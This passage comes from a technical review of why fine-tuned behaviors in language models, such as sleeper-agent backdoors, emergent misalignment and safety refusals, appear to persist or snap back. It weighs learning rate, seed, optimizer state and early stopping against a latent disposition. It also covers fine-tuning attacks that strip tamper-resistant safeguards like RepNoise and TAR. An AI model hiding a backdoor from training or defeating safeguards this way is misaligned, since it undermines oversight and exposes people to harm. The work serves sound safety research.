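The timing gives little support to reading this curve as a model that complied for a while and then went back to its own purposes. Removal training was still under way when the phrase returned, and the test prompts had not changed, so a model trying to protect its backdoor from training had no new reason to reveal it. An experimenter who stops at the low point will report that the backdoor is gone, when continuing would have led them to report that it persists. Repeating the run with the training examples in a different order would at least show whether the return depends on one particular sequence of updates.

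### Safeguards that seemed durable

The same problem affects research on good behavior. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune its safeguards away, and some researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist this. In their experiments, reversal training is an attack that the safeguards are meant to survive. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test could overturn the published results.

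One method, RepNoise, pushes the internal activity of Llama-2-7B-Chat toward random noise when it processes harmful questions and answers. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other method, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), lowers Llama-3-8B's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology to the level of guessing, then trains the model against simulated attacks. Its developers claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

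Qi and colleagues first reran the original tests with the original code, changing only the order of the training examples. RepNoise's code had switched shuffling off, so every run had come out the same. TAR's code enabled shuffling, but a later step in the software could disable it or override the chosen random seed. Qi and colleagues restored shuffling and ran each attack five times.

The new results included both the published figures and successful attacks. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five RepNoise runs was almost as harmful as a model with no added protection. For TAR, the developers had reported that accuracy stayed at about 25 percent, the level of guessing, in two of the attacks and rose to about 45 percent in a third. The most accurate of the five new runs passed 60 percent for each of the three attacks, compared with 71 percent for the original Llama.

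The training code also affected the result. When Qi and colleagues replaced RepNoise's custom code with a standard trainer from Hugging Face, the protected model became as vulnerable as the unprotected one. The custom code had computed the loss over both the answers and the padding, the filler tokens that make all the texts in a batch equally long. Part of the attack's training signal therefore came from predicting filler.

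TAR offers the clearest case of an optimization artifact. In attacks that the safeguard seemed to survive, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that these updates damaged the model so that it could no longer recover the lost knowledge. When they raised the learning rate over 100 steps instead of 30 and then lowered it, the spike largely disappeared. The attack now recovered most of the lost accuracy every time, with no noticeable increase in computation. The original attacks had failed because training broke down, which is hard to distinguish from a durable safeguard on a graph of test scores.

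Averaging results across attacks can hide such failures. TAR's headline figure was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on one dataset with different settings. Only two attacks trained a low-rank adapter, so although they largely broke the safeguard, they barely changed the average.

These problems affect more than two methods. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best methods hold for only several hundred. In their own comparison of 21 models, they searched over training settings for every pairing of model and attack, and excluded any result in which the attack lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Even so, they saw signs that the training which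 turns a base model into an assistant affects how well its refusals resist tampering, but in opposite directions in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

### Safety lost by accident

Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken an assistant's safety training, as it did in Bach and colleagues' experiment, and elasticity is supposed to explain this. Kim, Kwak and colleagues tested how much of the loss comes from the training settings in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. With commonly used settings, the model gave unsafe answers to 15.96 percent of harmful prompts. When they adjusted the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined in each update, the rate was 4.62 percent, and the model was about as useful as before. They gave the gentler runs additional passes through the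 data to check that the model had not simply learned less.

Ji and colleagues' theorem doesn't include any of these settings. The pretraining data, the alignment data and the new data stayed the same size, yet most of the apparent return to an unsafe state disappeared. The remaining 4.62 percent may still reflect the kind of pull Ji and colleagues describe, but a researcher who ran only the first version would have overestimated the pull more than threefold.

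Even the random seed can affect the results of fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model after four passes through the Dolly dataset, one copy complied with 73 percent of harmful requests and another with 82 percent. Some of that gap comes from randomness in how the models generate answers. All the copies were still much less safe than the original, so only the size of the effect varied.

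Fraser and colleagues also produced evidence against attributing too much to training mechanics. They kept the questions from Dolly and a second dataset but replaced the human-written answers with the Llama model's own. Fine-tuning on these answers with the same procedure did far less damage to safety, and the researchers concluded that the content or format of the data was the main cause of the damage. The comparison isn't a pure test of content, because a model's own answers are already likely under its current weights. The gradients from such answers largely cancel out, so there is little to push the weights in any consistent direction. But the comparison does rule out the idea that fine-tuning alone accounts for the harm, whatever the data.

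### Why sensitivity to the setup does not rule out a latent disposition

When a result changes with the optimizer or the seed, training mechanics alone become a more plausible explanation, and the likelihood ratio moves toward 1. This weakens the evidence for a latent disposition, but it is not evidence that the model had none, because a real disposition would also show up under some settings and not others.

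The safeguard experiments illustrate this well because Llama-3-8B is known to have answered most of the biology questions correctly before TAR. The first version of the protected model scored 24.0 percent on the standard test, which suggested that the knowledge was gone. When Qi and colleagues added only the marker that normally opens a text, the score rose to 39.8 percent. When they used the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers, the score exceeded 45 percent. Much of the knowledge was still present, but the score depended heavily on the setup.

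TAR's developers later released a second version that stayed near chance in every format. But this model also gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions and scored 4.8 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original Llama. A low score from a model this impaired is weak evidence about what information it retains.

Snap-back in a model protected with RepNoise is strong evidence that the harmful knowledge persisted. Fine-tuning on 100 examples with no harmful questions or answers restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues argue that a model cannot learn about a subject from data that contains no information on it, so the information must have remained in the model. This reasoning works for knowledge, but it applies poorly to the realignment of GPT-4o, because the secure code used there was itself an example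 of good behavior.

Examining the network's internal activity may not settle such cases, because that evidence also depends on how the model was trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues studied models deliberately trained to misbehave. They found that how easily interpretability tools can detect the hidden behavior depends strongly on the training method. A feature that is easy to find in one model may be much harder to find in another that behaves the same way.

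## Learning rate and length of training

Persistence experiments often report how many steps of reversal training a behavior survived. That count depends on both the behavior and the dose of training, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. In the sleeper-agent replication, cutting the learning rate to a third made pirate training take more than ten times as many steps. A model much simpler than any language model shows how much the dose alone can affect such results.

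### A model with one weight

Suppose that a model has a single weight, z, and shows a behavior with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The probability is 50 percent at z = 0, 99 percent at z = ln 99 ≈ 4.6, and 99.99 percent at z = ln 9,999 ≈ 9.2. This model was not pretrained, so it has no older disposition to return to.

Installation training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, −ln p. The gradient of this loss with respect to z is −(1 − p), so with small steps, gradient descent raises z at the speed

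dz/dt = 1 − p = 1 / (1 + e^z)

where t is the dose. Progress slows as the behavior becomes more certain, because there is less and less error to correct. Rearranging gives (1 + e^z) dz = dt, and integrating from a low value of z to a high one gives

installation dose = (z_high + e^z_high) − (z_low + e^z_low)

Going from 50 to 99 percent therefore takes 4.6 + 99 − 1, or about 103. Going from 50 to 99.99 percent takes 9.2 + 9,999 − 1, or about 10,000.

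Reversal training minimizes −ln(1 − p), whose gradient is p. Now z falls at speed p, which is fastest when the behavior is nearly certain. The same method gives

reversal dose = (z_high − e^−z_high) − (z_low − e^−z_low)

Falling from 99 to 50 percent takes 4.6 − 0.01 + 1, or about 5.6. Falling from 99.99 to 50 percent takes about 10.2.

| Range of the behavior's probability | Dose to raise it | Dose to lower it again |
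|---|---|---|
| 50% to 99% | 103 | 5.6 |
| 50% to 99.99% | 10,007 | 10.2 |
| 1% to 99% | 108 | 108 |

The number of steps equals the dose divided by the learning rate. The fall from 99 to 50 percent takes 56 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 560 steps at 0.01.

In the first row, reversal is 18 times as fast as installation because a model that is confidently wrong receives a large gradient. This model has no older disposition to return to, but an observer might conclude from the speed of reversal that the behavior was a thin layer over one.

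In the second row, an installation dose almost 100 times as large raises the behavior's probability by less than one percentage point, which a test with 100 prompts could easily miss. Yet the model with more training takes 1.8 times as long to reverse. Two models with the same measured score can therefore differ in persistence just because one trained for longer. Each tenfold increase in the installation dose adds only about 2.3 to the reversal dose.

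The asymmetry disappears when both directions cover the full range between 1 and 99 percent. Training is faster before the halfway point in either direction, and going from 1 to 50 percent also takes only 5.6. Reversal looks easy in the first row because installation was measured to near-certainty and reversal only to 50 percent. Researchers comparing the two directions should use mirrored thresholds.

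A language model has billions of weights that affect many behaviors at once, and researchers usually train it with Adam, which enlarges small gradients and would narrow the gap between 103 and 5.6. Because of these differences, the one-weight model doesn't predict real step counts, but it shows that fast reversal can happen without a latent disposition.

### Equal loss, different models

In the one-weight model, the learning rate changes only the speed of training, because every run passes through the same values of z. In a real network, it can also change where training ends up. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on assistant conversations at a range of learning rates. They tracked the training loss and the average accuracy on six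 general tests. Accuracy fell in every run, but at any given training loss, it had fallen further in the runs with higher learning rates.

Rofin and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal features had rotated. For a given layer, they found the k directions in which its activity varied most, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the angles between the two sets:

mean principal angle = (1/k) × Σ arccos(σᵢ)

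Each σᵢ measures how closely two directions align. It equals 1 when they coincide, so an unchanged model has an angle of zero. At equal loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles, and most of the difference appeared early in training.

Their explanation is that the drop in loss grows more slowly than the step size, while the rotation of the features does not. As an invented example, suppose a small step lowers the loss by 10 units and rotates the features by 1 degree, while a step twice as large lowers the loss by 16 units and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 80 units then takes eight small steps and 8 degrees of rotation, or five large steps and 10 degrees. Some of the extra forgetting may have a simpler cause, which is that the weights moved farther, since two runs can reach the same loss after moving their weights different distances.

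In reversal experiments, two runs can therefore fit the corrective data equally well and still leave different amounts of the earlier behavior. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found such a difference in useful skills when they trained a model on chemistry questions and then on choosing software tools. With a high learning rate and large batches in the tool-use stage, the model scored 64 percent on tool use but lost much of what it had learned about chemistry. When they lowered both settings in that stage alone, the model learned tool use and kept its chemistry. Someone who saw only the first run might have concluded that the chemistry training was superficial.

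In a separate test on tool use, Joshi and colleagues found that the gentler settings lowered performance on the new task by only about 1 percentage point and preserved about 9 points more on a set of general abilities.

A high learning rate can also remove old behavior without teaching anything useful in its place. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to classify the stance of a text, using 64 updates at each of five rates. At the lowest rate, 10⁻⁷, the model kept 97 percent of its previously correct answers on other tasks, and its accuracy on the new task rose by 12 points. At the highest, 10⁻⁵, it kept 33 percent, and accuracy on the new task fell by 2 points. If an unwanted behavior had disappeared at the highest rate, that would be little evidence of how entrenched it was, because the model also lost most of its correct answers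 on other tasks.

### Why pretraining can make a model easier to disturb

The same fine-tuning can also damage one model more than another. Part of the reason may be sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves around the model's current weights and is defined as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

Sharpness limits the learning rate that a model can tolerate. Take a bowl-shaped loss, ½λx², where λ is the sharpness and x is the distance from the bottom. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. The new distance is smaller only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires

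λ < 2/η

Above this threshold, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the previous one. Networks trained with plain gradient descent tend to become sharper until they reach the threshold, then hover around it. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which raises the threshold and lets the model settle in a sharper region. Language model training uses noisier data and adaptive optimizers such as Adam, so this account may describe it only approximately.

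Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation that connects curvature to forgetting. Near the end of pretraining, the gradient of the pretraining loss is small, so a small change to the weights affects that loss mainly through its curvature:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in the direction of movement)

If one model has five times the curvature of another in that direction, the same change to its weights causes about five times as much forgetting.

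This would help explain a puzzle in earlier work. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. The checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one from 2.3 trillion, but it did worse on several tests after fine-tuning. They called this catastrophic overtraining, and did not see it in OLMo-7B, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

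The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one pretraining run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained on more text and had also reached a lower rate. Rofin and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the falling rate. They estimated sharpness by adding a little random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers held the rate constant and then cut it, sharpness stayed flat until the cut and then rose steeply. From the cut onward, SmolLM3 also forgot more under the same fine-tuning. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports the same link between a falling rate and rising sharpness.

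But a direct test by Rofin and colleagues failed. They resumed SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate cut halfway through. Sharpness was similar in both runs and even seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that their change of pretraining text affected the result.

Watts and colleagues have stronger evidence that the learning rate schedule affects forgetting, because they varied it themselves while pretraining small models. Models pretrained with a higher peak rate or a shorter final decay forgot less at the same fine-tuning loss. They forgot least with the shortest decay tested, 5 percent of training, although a 20 percent decay gave the best base model. The amount of pretraining text may also matter. Springer and colleagues pretrained small models and lowered the rate to zero in every run, yet the models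 that had seen more text were easier to disturb. But with this schedule, longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so the effect of more text is hard to separate from the effect of those extra steps.

These findings suggest another explanation for some of the evidence for elasticity. Ji and colleagues found that TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining lost their fine-tuned behavior faster, which they interpreted as a stronger pull toward the pretrained distribution. If the learning rate was falling between those checkpoints, the loss may have been sharper around the later ones. The same fine-tuning would then have disturbed them more, whichever direction it pushed them.

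### Stopping before misalignment spreads

The length of training also affects whether a behavior appears at all. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, and a copy of each on secure code instead. Both versions then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model counted as emergently misaligned only if its completions were significantly worse than its copy's. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect with both random seeds, and three others showed it with one.

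Each run lasted about 40 steps. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly worse than its secure-code copy. By then, the models had acquired an average of 93 percent of their final skill at writing insecure code, and none had acquired less than 75 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1's last such checkpoint came at step 8, when it had learned 93 percent of the skill in one run and all of it in the other. Most of the training therefore took place after the task score had little room to rise, much as in the one-weight model.

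The method probably makes early stopping look somewhat better than it is. A difference can be real without being statistically significant, and choosing the last checkpoint that passes the test favors those that pass by chance.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service releases only the final model, so the researchers could not stop GPT-4o's training early and instead used the reduced learning rate described earlier. The gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 on a ten-point scale. The model kept nearly all of its task performance, so a failure to learn the task is unlikely to explain the smaller gap. But with the same number of steps, the lower rate also cuts the dose to 3 percent of its former value, so this one run cannot show whether smaller steps matter in themselves or only because they add up to less training.

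Early stopping worked much less well for harmful medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none reached 90 percent of its total improvement in training loss before that happened. Many of the 240 sentences are about harm and safety, so bad medical advice is already close to the behavior they test, and learning the task was hard to separate from becoming misaligned.

A safe score doesn't rule out a misaligned disposition. The researchers gave the early-stopped models system prompts meant to bring out bad behavior. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52 to 53 percent and well above the secure-code version's 21 to 27 percent. Its misalignment had apparently begun to form before the ordinary test could detect it. By contrast, when the prompt told the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1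 to be evil, it gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, closer to the secure-code version's 36 percent than to the fully trained version's 74 percent.

### A claim of hysteresis in preference training

Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past settings as well as its present ones. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports hysteresis in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for each pair is

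loss = −log σ(β × (r_preferred − r_rejected))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the one-weight model. Each r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model to its probability under a frozen reference copy, and β scales the difference between the two r values. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure to follow the preferences, although in the standard derivation of DPO a higher β also keeps the model closer to the reference.

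Pollanen trained Mistral-7B along two paths that ended at the same β. The short path had 200 steps at β = 0.01, and the long path had 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at β = 0.01. Pollanen then scored the model on three logic problems, where a positive score meant that it gave the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Over five seeds, the average score was +0.29 after the short path and −0.12 after the long one. The model was also worse at following format instructions after the long path. Pollanen concluded that training at a high β causes losses that remain after β is lowered.

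The difference had the same direction for all five seeds, so it is probably not just noise. A t-test on the logic scores gave p = 0.032. A rank-based test gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value it can produce with five pairs.

The long path had twice as many steps, and the extra training may have lowered its score. Pollanen presents the extra steps as making the result more striking, since the model did worse despite more training. The obvious control is 400 steps at β = 0.01, but Pollanen reports no such run. If that run also scored about −0.12, the length of training would explain the result without any lasting effect of the higher β. If it stayed near +0.29, the case for hysteresis would be much stronger. The control should also pause and restart training after 200 steps if the long path did, so that the restart affects both runs equally.

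### An effect that a rate sweep did not remove

Some changes in behavior are less sensitive to the learning rate. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open models already trained to write out their reasoning before answering. They used chemistry questions with sample responses that had no separate reasoning section, then counted how often each model still wrote a complete reasoning section. On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B stopped doing so entirely, even as its accuracy improved.

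The model's results on school mathematics problems suggest that it had lost the tendency to write out its reasoning more than the ability to do so. It wrote complete reasoning for 60 percent of the problems and answered 80 percent of the problems correctly. When it wrote out its reasoning, it was right 98 percent of the time.

Before these experiments, Twist and colleagues had fine-tuned each model at three learning rates: the one they later used, half that rate and twice that rate. At the lowest rate, the models generally kept their reasoning for longer but learned less chemistry. At the highest, they lost their reasoning faster. The rate affected when Llama-R1-8B collapsed on chemistry questions, while Qwen3-8B collapsed quickly at all three rates. Changing the learning rate affected how quickly and severely the models lost their reasoning but did not prevent the loss.

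The sweep covered only a fourfold range of learning rates, with one run per model at each rate, whereas the GPT-4o experiment lowered the rate more than thirtyfold. Twist and colleagues also didn't compare the runs at equal chemistry skill, so a lower rate might still preserve more reasoning for the same gain in chemistry.

Changing the training signal had a larger effect. Twist and colleagues gave every training example an empty reasoning section but excluded that section from the loss, so training did not reward the models for leaving it blank. Three of the four models then kept much more of their reasoning on chemistry questions than under standard training, which had made it collapse. Much of that collapse therefore came from what the examples taught the models, and the learning rate mainly determined how quickly they learned it.

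### Comparing at matched loss and capability

Researchers can vary the learning rate in both stages to distinguish the effects of a disposition from those of the amount of training. They would train the behavior in at several rates and stop each run at the same loss on new examples of the behavior. Loss is a better stopping criterion than a behavior score because it keeps changing after the score has nearly reached its limit. In the one-weight model, the loss is about 0.01 when the score is 99 percent and 0.0001 when it is 99.99 percent.

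Earlier training can also go undetected when scores are low. The traces that Huang and colleagues found at matched scores also appeared when they used positive film reviews instead of bad advice, and in one repetition the traces grew steadily with the length of the earlier training.

Researchers would then run reversal training at several rates and lengths, and compare how much of the behavior remains when the runs reach the same loss on the corrective data. Watts and colleagues used a similar method to study forgetting. They fine-tuned each small model at rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², chose a target loss, and compared the models by the least forgetting among runs that reached it. The pretraining method still made a large difference. After fine-tuning on code to the same loss, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 in a model pretrained with standard AdamW, but by only 0.1 in one pretrained with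 a method that favors flatter regions of the loss landscape. A difference in persistence between two models can therefore remain after a careful sweep and still come from how sensitive each model is to changes in its weights.

The runs should also have similar general abilities at the point of comparison, so that a badly damaged model doesn't count as a successful reversal. An average score is not enough to check this. In one experiment by Cho and colleagues, 3.6 percent of the answers on other tasks changed from right to wrong, but about as many changed from wrong to right, so the average barely moved and the losses showed up only in a comparison of individual answers.

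A single run at a low rate can't replace the sweep, because a low rate doesn't always do less damage to existing abilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning examples at two rates. After one pass through the data, the model's score for following exact instructions had fallen from 64 percent to 54 percent at the higher rate and 41 percent at the lower one. A second pass at the lower rate raised the score by only one point. The low-rate model had also learned less mathematics, so the two runs were at different stages of learning. If one behavior outlasts another at every combination of rate and length that reaches the same loss and leaves general abilities intact, the learning rate and the amount of training are unlikely to be the reason.

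## Choice of optimizer and leftover optimizer state

Two reversal runs with the same data, learning rate and number of steps can move a model by very different amounts, because the optimizer sets how far each gradient moves a weight. Adam and AdamW set this distance partly from earlier gradients, so if a researcher keeps the optimizer state from installation training, reversal training starts with step sizes suited to the installation data.

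### Adam's two running averages

Adam updates its two running averages for each weight whenever a new gradient g arrives:

m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

The first moment, m, also called momentum, tracks the direction of recent gradients, and the second moment, v, tracks their size. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ are commonly 0.9 and 0.999, so m mostly reflects about the last ten gradients and v about the last thousand.

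Both averages start at zero, which makes their early values too small. Adam corrects this bias with a counter, k, of the updates so far, and then moves the weight:

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵏ)  and  v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵏ)

new weight = old weight − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

On the first update of a fresh Adam optimizer, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so the weight moves by an amount equal to the learning rate. It moves by the same amount on each later update while the gradient stays the same.

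When the training data suddenly change, the old gradients' share of m falls below 10 percent after 22 updates. The same decline in v takes about 2,300 updates, and until then Adam scales the new gradients largely by the size of the old ones.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a weight's past gradients were about 0.01 in size, with no consistent sign, and the new data produce a gradient of 1. The carried-over averages are m = 0 and v = 0.0001. After one update, m is 0.1 and v is about 0.0011, whose square root is 0.033. The step is 0.1 / 0.033, or about three times the learning rate, while a fresh optimizer's step would have equaled the learning rate.

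Now suppose the past gradients had a magnitude of about 1, again with no consistent sign, and the new ones are a steady 0.01. The carried-over v is 1. After one update, m is 0.001 and √v is still almost exactly 1, so the step is a thousandth the size of a fresh optimizer's. The table shows how both cases develop when the new gradient stays constant.

| Updates since the data changed | Step size when gradients go from 0.01 to 1 (fresh optimizer = 1) | Step size when gradients go from 1 to 0.01 (fresh optimizer = 1) |
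|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.016 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.83 |

When gradients grow, the steps keep getting larger until about the 12th update, because m catches up with the new gradient much faster than v does. Over the first 100 updates, the weight moves more than four times as far as it would with a fresh optimizer. An observer would see the behavior change abruptly and might call it snap-back.

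When gradients shrink, the weight moves about as far in 1,000 updates as it would in 13 updates with a fresh optimizer. The steps don't reach half the size of a fresh optimizer's steps until about update 8,100. A behavior that survives 1,000 steps of this reversal training would look very persistent, although the training has had little effect so far. In practice, m would rarely be exactly zero at the switch. A typical leftover value of about 0.23 would push the weight in an arbitrary direction, about as far as the new gradients push it in the next 200 updates.

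Both situations can plausibly occur in fine-tuning. In the one-weight model of the previous section, the gradient is −0.01 when installation has brought the behavior to 99 percent, and it jumps to +0.99 when reversal starts. If training had stayed near 99 percent for long enough, the first reversal step would be about 2.7 times as large with the carried-over optimizer state as with a fresh optimizer. The opposite could happen if installation ends on varied data with large, conflicting gradients and the reversal data are examples that the model already handles well. Critics of the sleeper-agent experiment argued that such examples produce gradients too small to remove a backdoor. A fresh Adam optimizer weakens that argument because it turns small gradients into full-sized steps as long as they point consistently in one direction, but a large leftover v would keep those steps small.

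### Bias correction, warmup and clipping

Bias correction matters for a fresh optimizer but does little for one that has run for thousands of updates, because both divisors are then close to 1. It still matters after a short installation run. If the small gradients had lasted only 300 updates, the first carried-over step would be 1.6 times a fresh one instead of three times. The slow case would hardly improve, still taking about 6,800 updates to reach half speed. The correction also fails if a coding mistake leaves the counter at a high value when m and v are cleared. The first step is then 3.2 times too large, whatever the gradient.

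Warmup starts a stage with a learning rate near zero and raises it gradually. A 100-step warmup cuts the tenth step in the growing-gradient case from 6.5 to 0.65 times the full learning rate. But when warmup ends, the steps are still 3.2 times as large as a fresh optimizer's, because v takes far more than 100 updates to adjust. In the shrinking-gradient case, warmup slows training further.

Gradient clipping scales down the whole model's gradient when its length exceeds a limit, often 1. If clipping cuts the new gradient in the first case from 1 to 0.1, the first step is 0.95 times a fresh optimizer's, so the jump seems to be gone. But if the gradient stays at 0.1, the steps grow to 5.1 times a fresh optimizer's by update 19. Clipping doesn't change new gradients that are already small.

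Lowering β₂ reduces the effect of leftover state more than any of these. At 0.95, the growing-gradient steps never exceed about 1.1 times a fresh optimizer's, and the shrinking-gradient steps reach half the size of a fresh optimizer's after about 160 updates. β₂ determines how long the leftover state lasts, so readers can't work this out if a paper reports carrying over Adam's state but doesn't give β₂.

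### Experiments that reset or swap the state

Researchers in reinforcement learning met this problem earlier. Their game-playing agents learn to predict future rewards, and the prediction target changes every few thousand updates, usually without the optimizer being reset. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, compared Adam's momentum with the current gradient just before and after each target change. Across 12 Atari games, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.389 to −0.002, so the old momentum carried no useful information about the new direction.

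Clearing the optimizer state at each change improved the agent's median score at every tested interval between changes, except an interval of one update. Resetting also helped with RMSProp, which keeps an average of squared gradients (v) but no momentum, so the leftover v must cause some of the harm.

In language models, leftover momentum from the previous stage seems to matter less. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained three small models (Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B) to classify the sentiment of texts for 600 updates, then their topic for 128 updates, and carried Adam's state across the switch. They split the loss on the old task into two parts:

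−log p(correct answer) = −log p(correct answer, given one of the old answers) − log p(any old answer)

The first part rises when the model confuses the old answers with each other, and the second part rises when it stops giving any of them. The second part rose in all 18 runs, while the first fell in 16. In three Pythia runs, the models no longer gave the correct old answer to any test text, but they still ranked it above the other old answer for 63 to 81 percent of the texts. Counting only the answers the models wrote in those runs would have shown a complete loss of the behavior.

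For 13 of the runs, Ruscio and colleagues then split every update into a term from past gradients, β₁ × m, and a term from the current gradient, and calculated how each affected the probability of the old answers. In all 13, past gradients lowered that probability over the course of training and current gradients raised it. The harmful past gradients came mostly from the new task. In one Pythia run, the four most recent gradients lowered the loss by 0.65 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms), those from 5 to 16 updates earlier raised it by 3.38, and older ones from the new task raised it by 1.84. Momentum inherited from the sentiment task added only 0.02, so clearing the momentum at the switch would have left almost all of this effect in place.

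Ruscio and colleagues also cleared the momentum at updates 8, 32 and 64 of the new task, then trained for another 32 steps. They left v unchanged and rescaled the first step after the reset to its original size, so that only its direction changed. Averaged over the three reset points, the old-task loss ended lower in all six Adam runs. For Pythia, it was 0.127 nats lower, and old-task accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher. Most of that benefit disappeared when they compared models that had learned the new task equally well. At one level of new-task loss, the reset models were 0.004 nats worse on the old task, and at another they were 0.026 nats better.

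The second moment had a much larger effect in a study of very small networks. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi (2026) trained networks to compress two signals into two numbers and then reconstruct both. One group of networks came to favor one signal because its input was less noisy, and the other group came to favor it because errors on it counted for more. After 500 updates, the two groups were equally specialized within margins set in advance. Takahashi then gave both groups ten updates that favored the other signal.

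With the old Adam state, 67.5 percent of the networks trained on the less noisy input switched to the other signal within those ten updates, compared with none of the networks trained with weighted errors. Both groups started near 0.34 on an index of specialization, and the first group lost 0.195 more than the second. With a fresh Adam optimizer, the difference was 0.010. Someone who saw only the runs with the old state could easily have concluded that the first group's preference was superficial and the second group's was entrenched.

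Takahashi repeated the experiment and swapped parts of the optimizer state between the groups without changing their weights. Swapping m left the difference at 0.198, but swapping v changed it from +0.197 to −0.127, so the group that had resisted the new training now changed faster. With the less noisy input, the gradients for the two signals had largely canceled, which kept v small in the encoder, the part of the network that compresses the signals. The small v made later steps there larger, much as in the growing-gradient case above. Equalizing the average scaling still left a difference of 0.088, so the average size of v was only part of the cause. The rest depended on which weights had large or small v.

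The effect peaked 10 to 20 updates after the change, and by update 500 the two groups had reached nearly the same point. But researchers often take snap-back measurements in this early period. Wang and colleagues, for example, reported that GPT-4o had recovered from emergent misalignment after 35 steps.

Resetting the optimizer state did not always remove the difference. With β₂ at 0.9, a reset widened the gap from 0.030 to 0.037 after 500 updates of initial training, and from 0.076 to 0.107 after 1,500. Some of the difference must therefore lie in the weights, and the old state can make it look smaller or larger. In an extension using temperature and humidity readings from a house, Takahashi could not match the groups at the start, so the evidence that equally specialized networks can respond differently comes only from artificial signals.

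The closest test on a behavioral trait points to momentum instead. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) studied subliminal transfer, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text does not express it. Xu trained a small Qwen model on lists of numbers from a model with a preference for owls, then copied only the resulting momentum into a matched model that had trained on neutral numbers. The copy changed none of the second model's outputs at first, but its weights and internal activity drifted from their previous course during further training on data without the owl signal. Reproducing the full change in behavior required copying both the weights and the momentum.

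Later training determined whether the leftover difference strengthened or weakened the preference. Xu designed three ways to continue training with the same leftover difference, and they changed the model's relative log-probability for the owl answer by an average of −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters showed the same ordering after eight further updates. Its effects were smaller but grew when training continued to 16 updates.

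Xu's results and Takahashi's are compatible. The owl and neutral lists probably produced gradients of similar size but slightly different direction, which affects m much more than v. Takahashi's two kinds of training produced gradients of very different sizes, which does affect v. Either average can therefore carry an effect from one stage to the next, and a researcher who resets only one may miss it.

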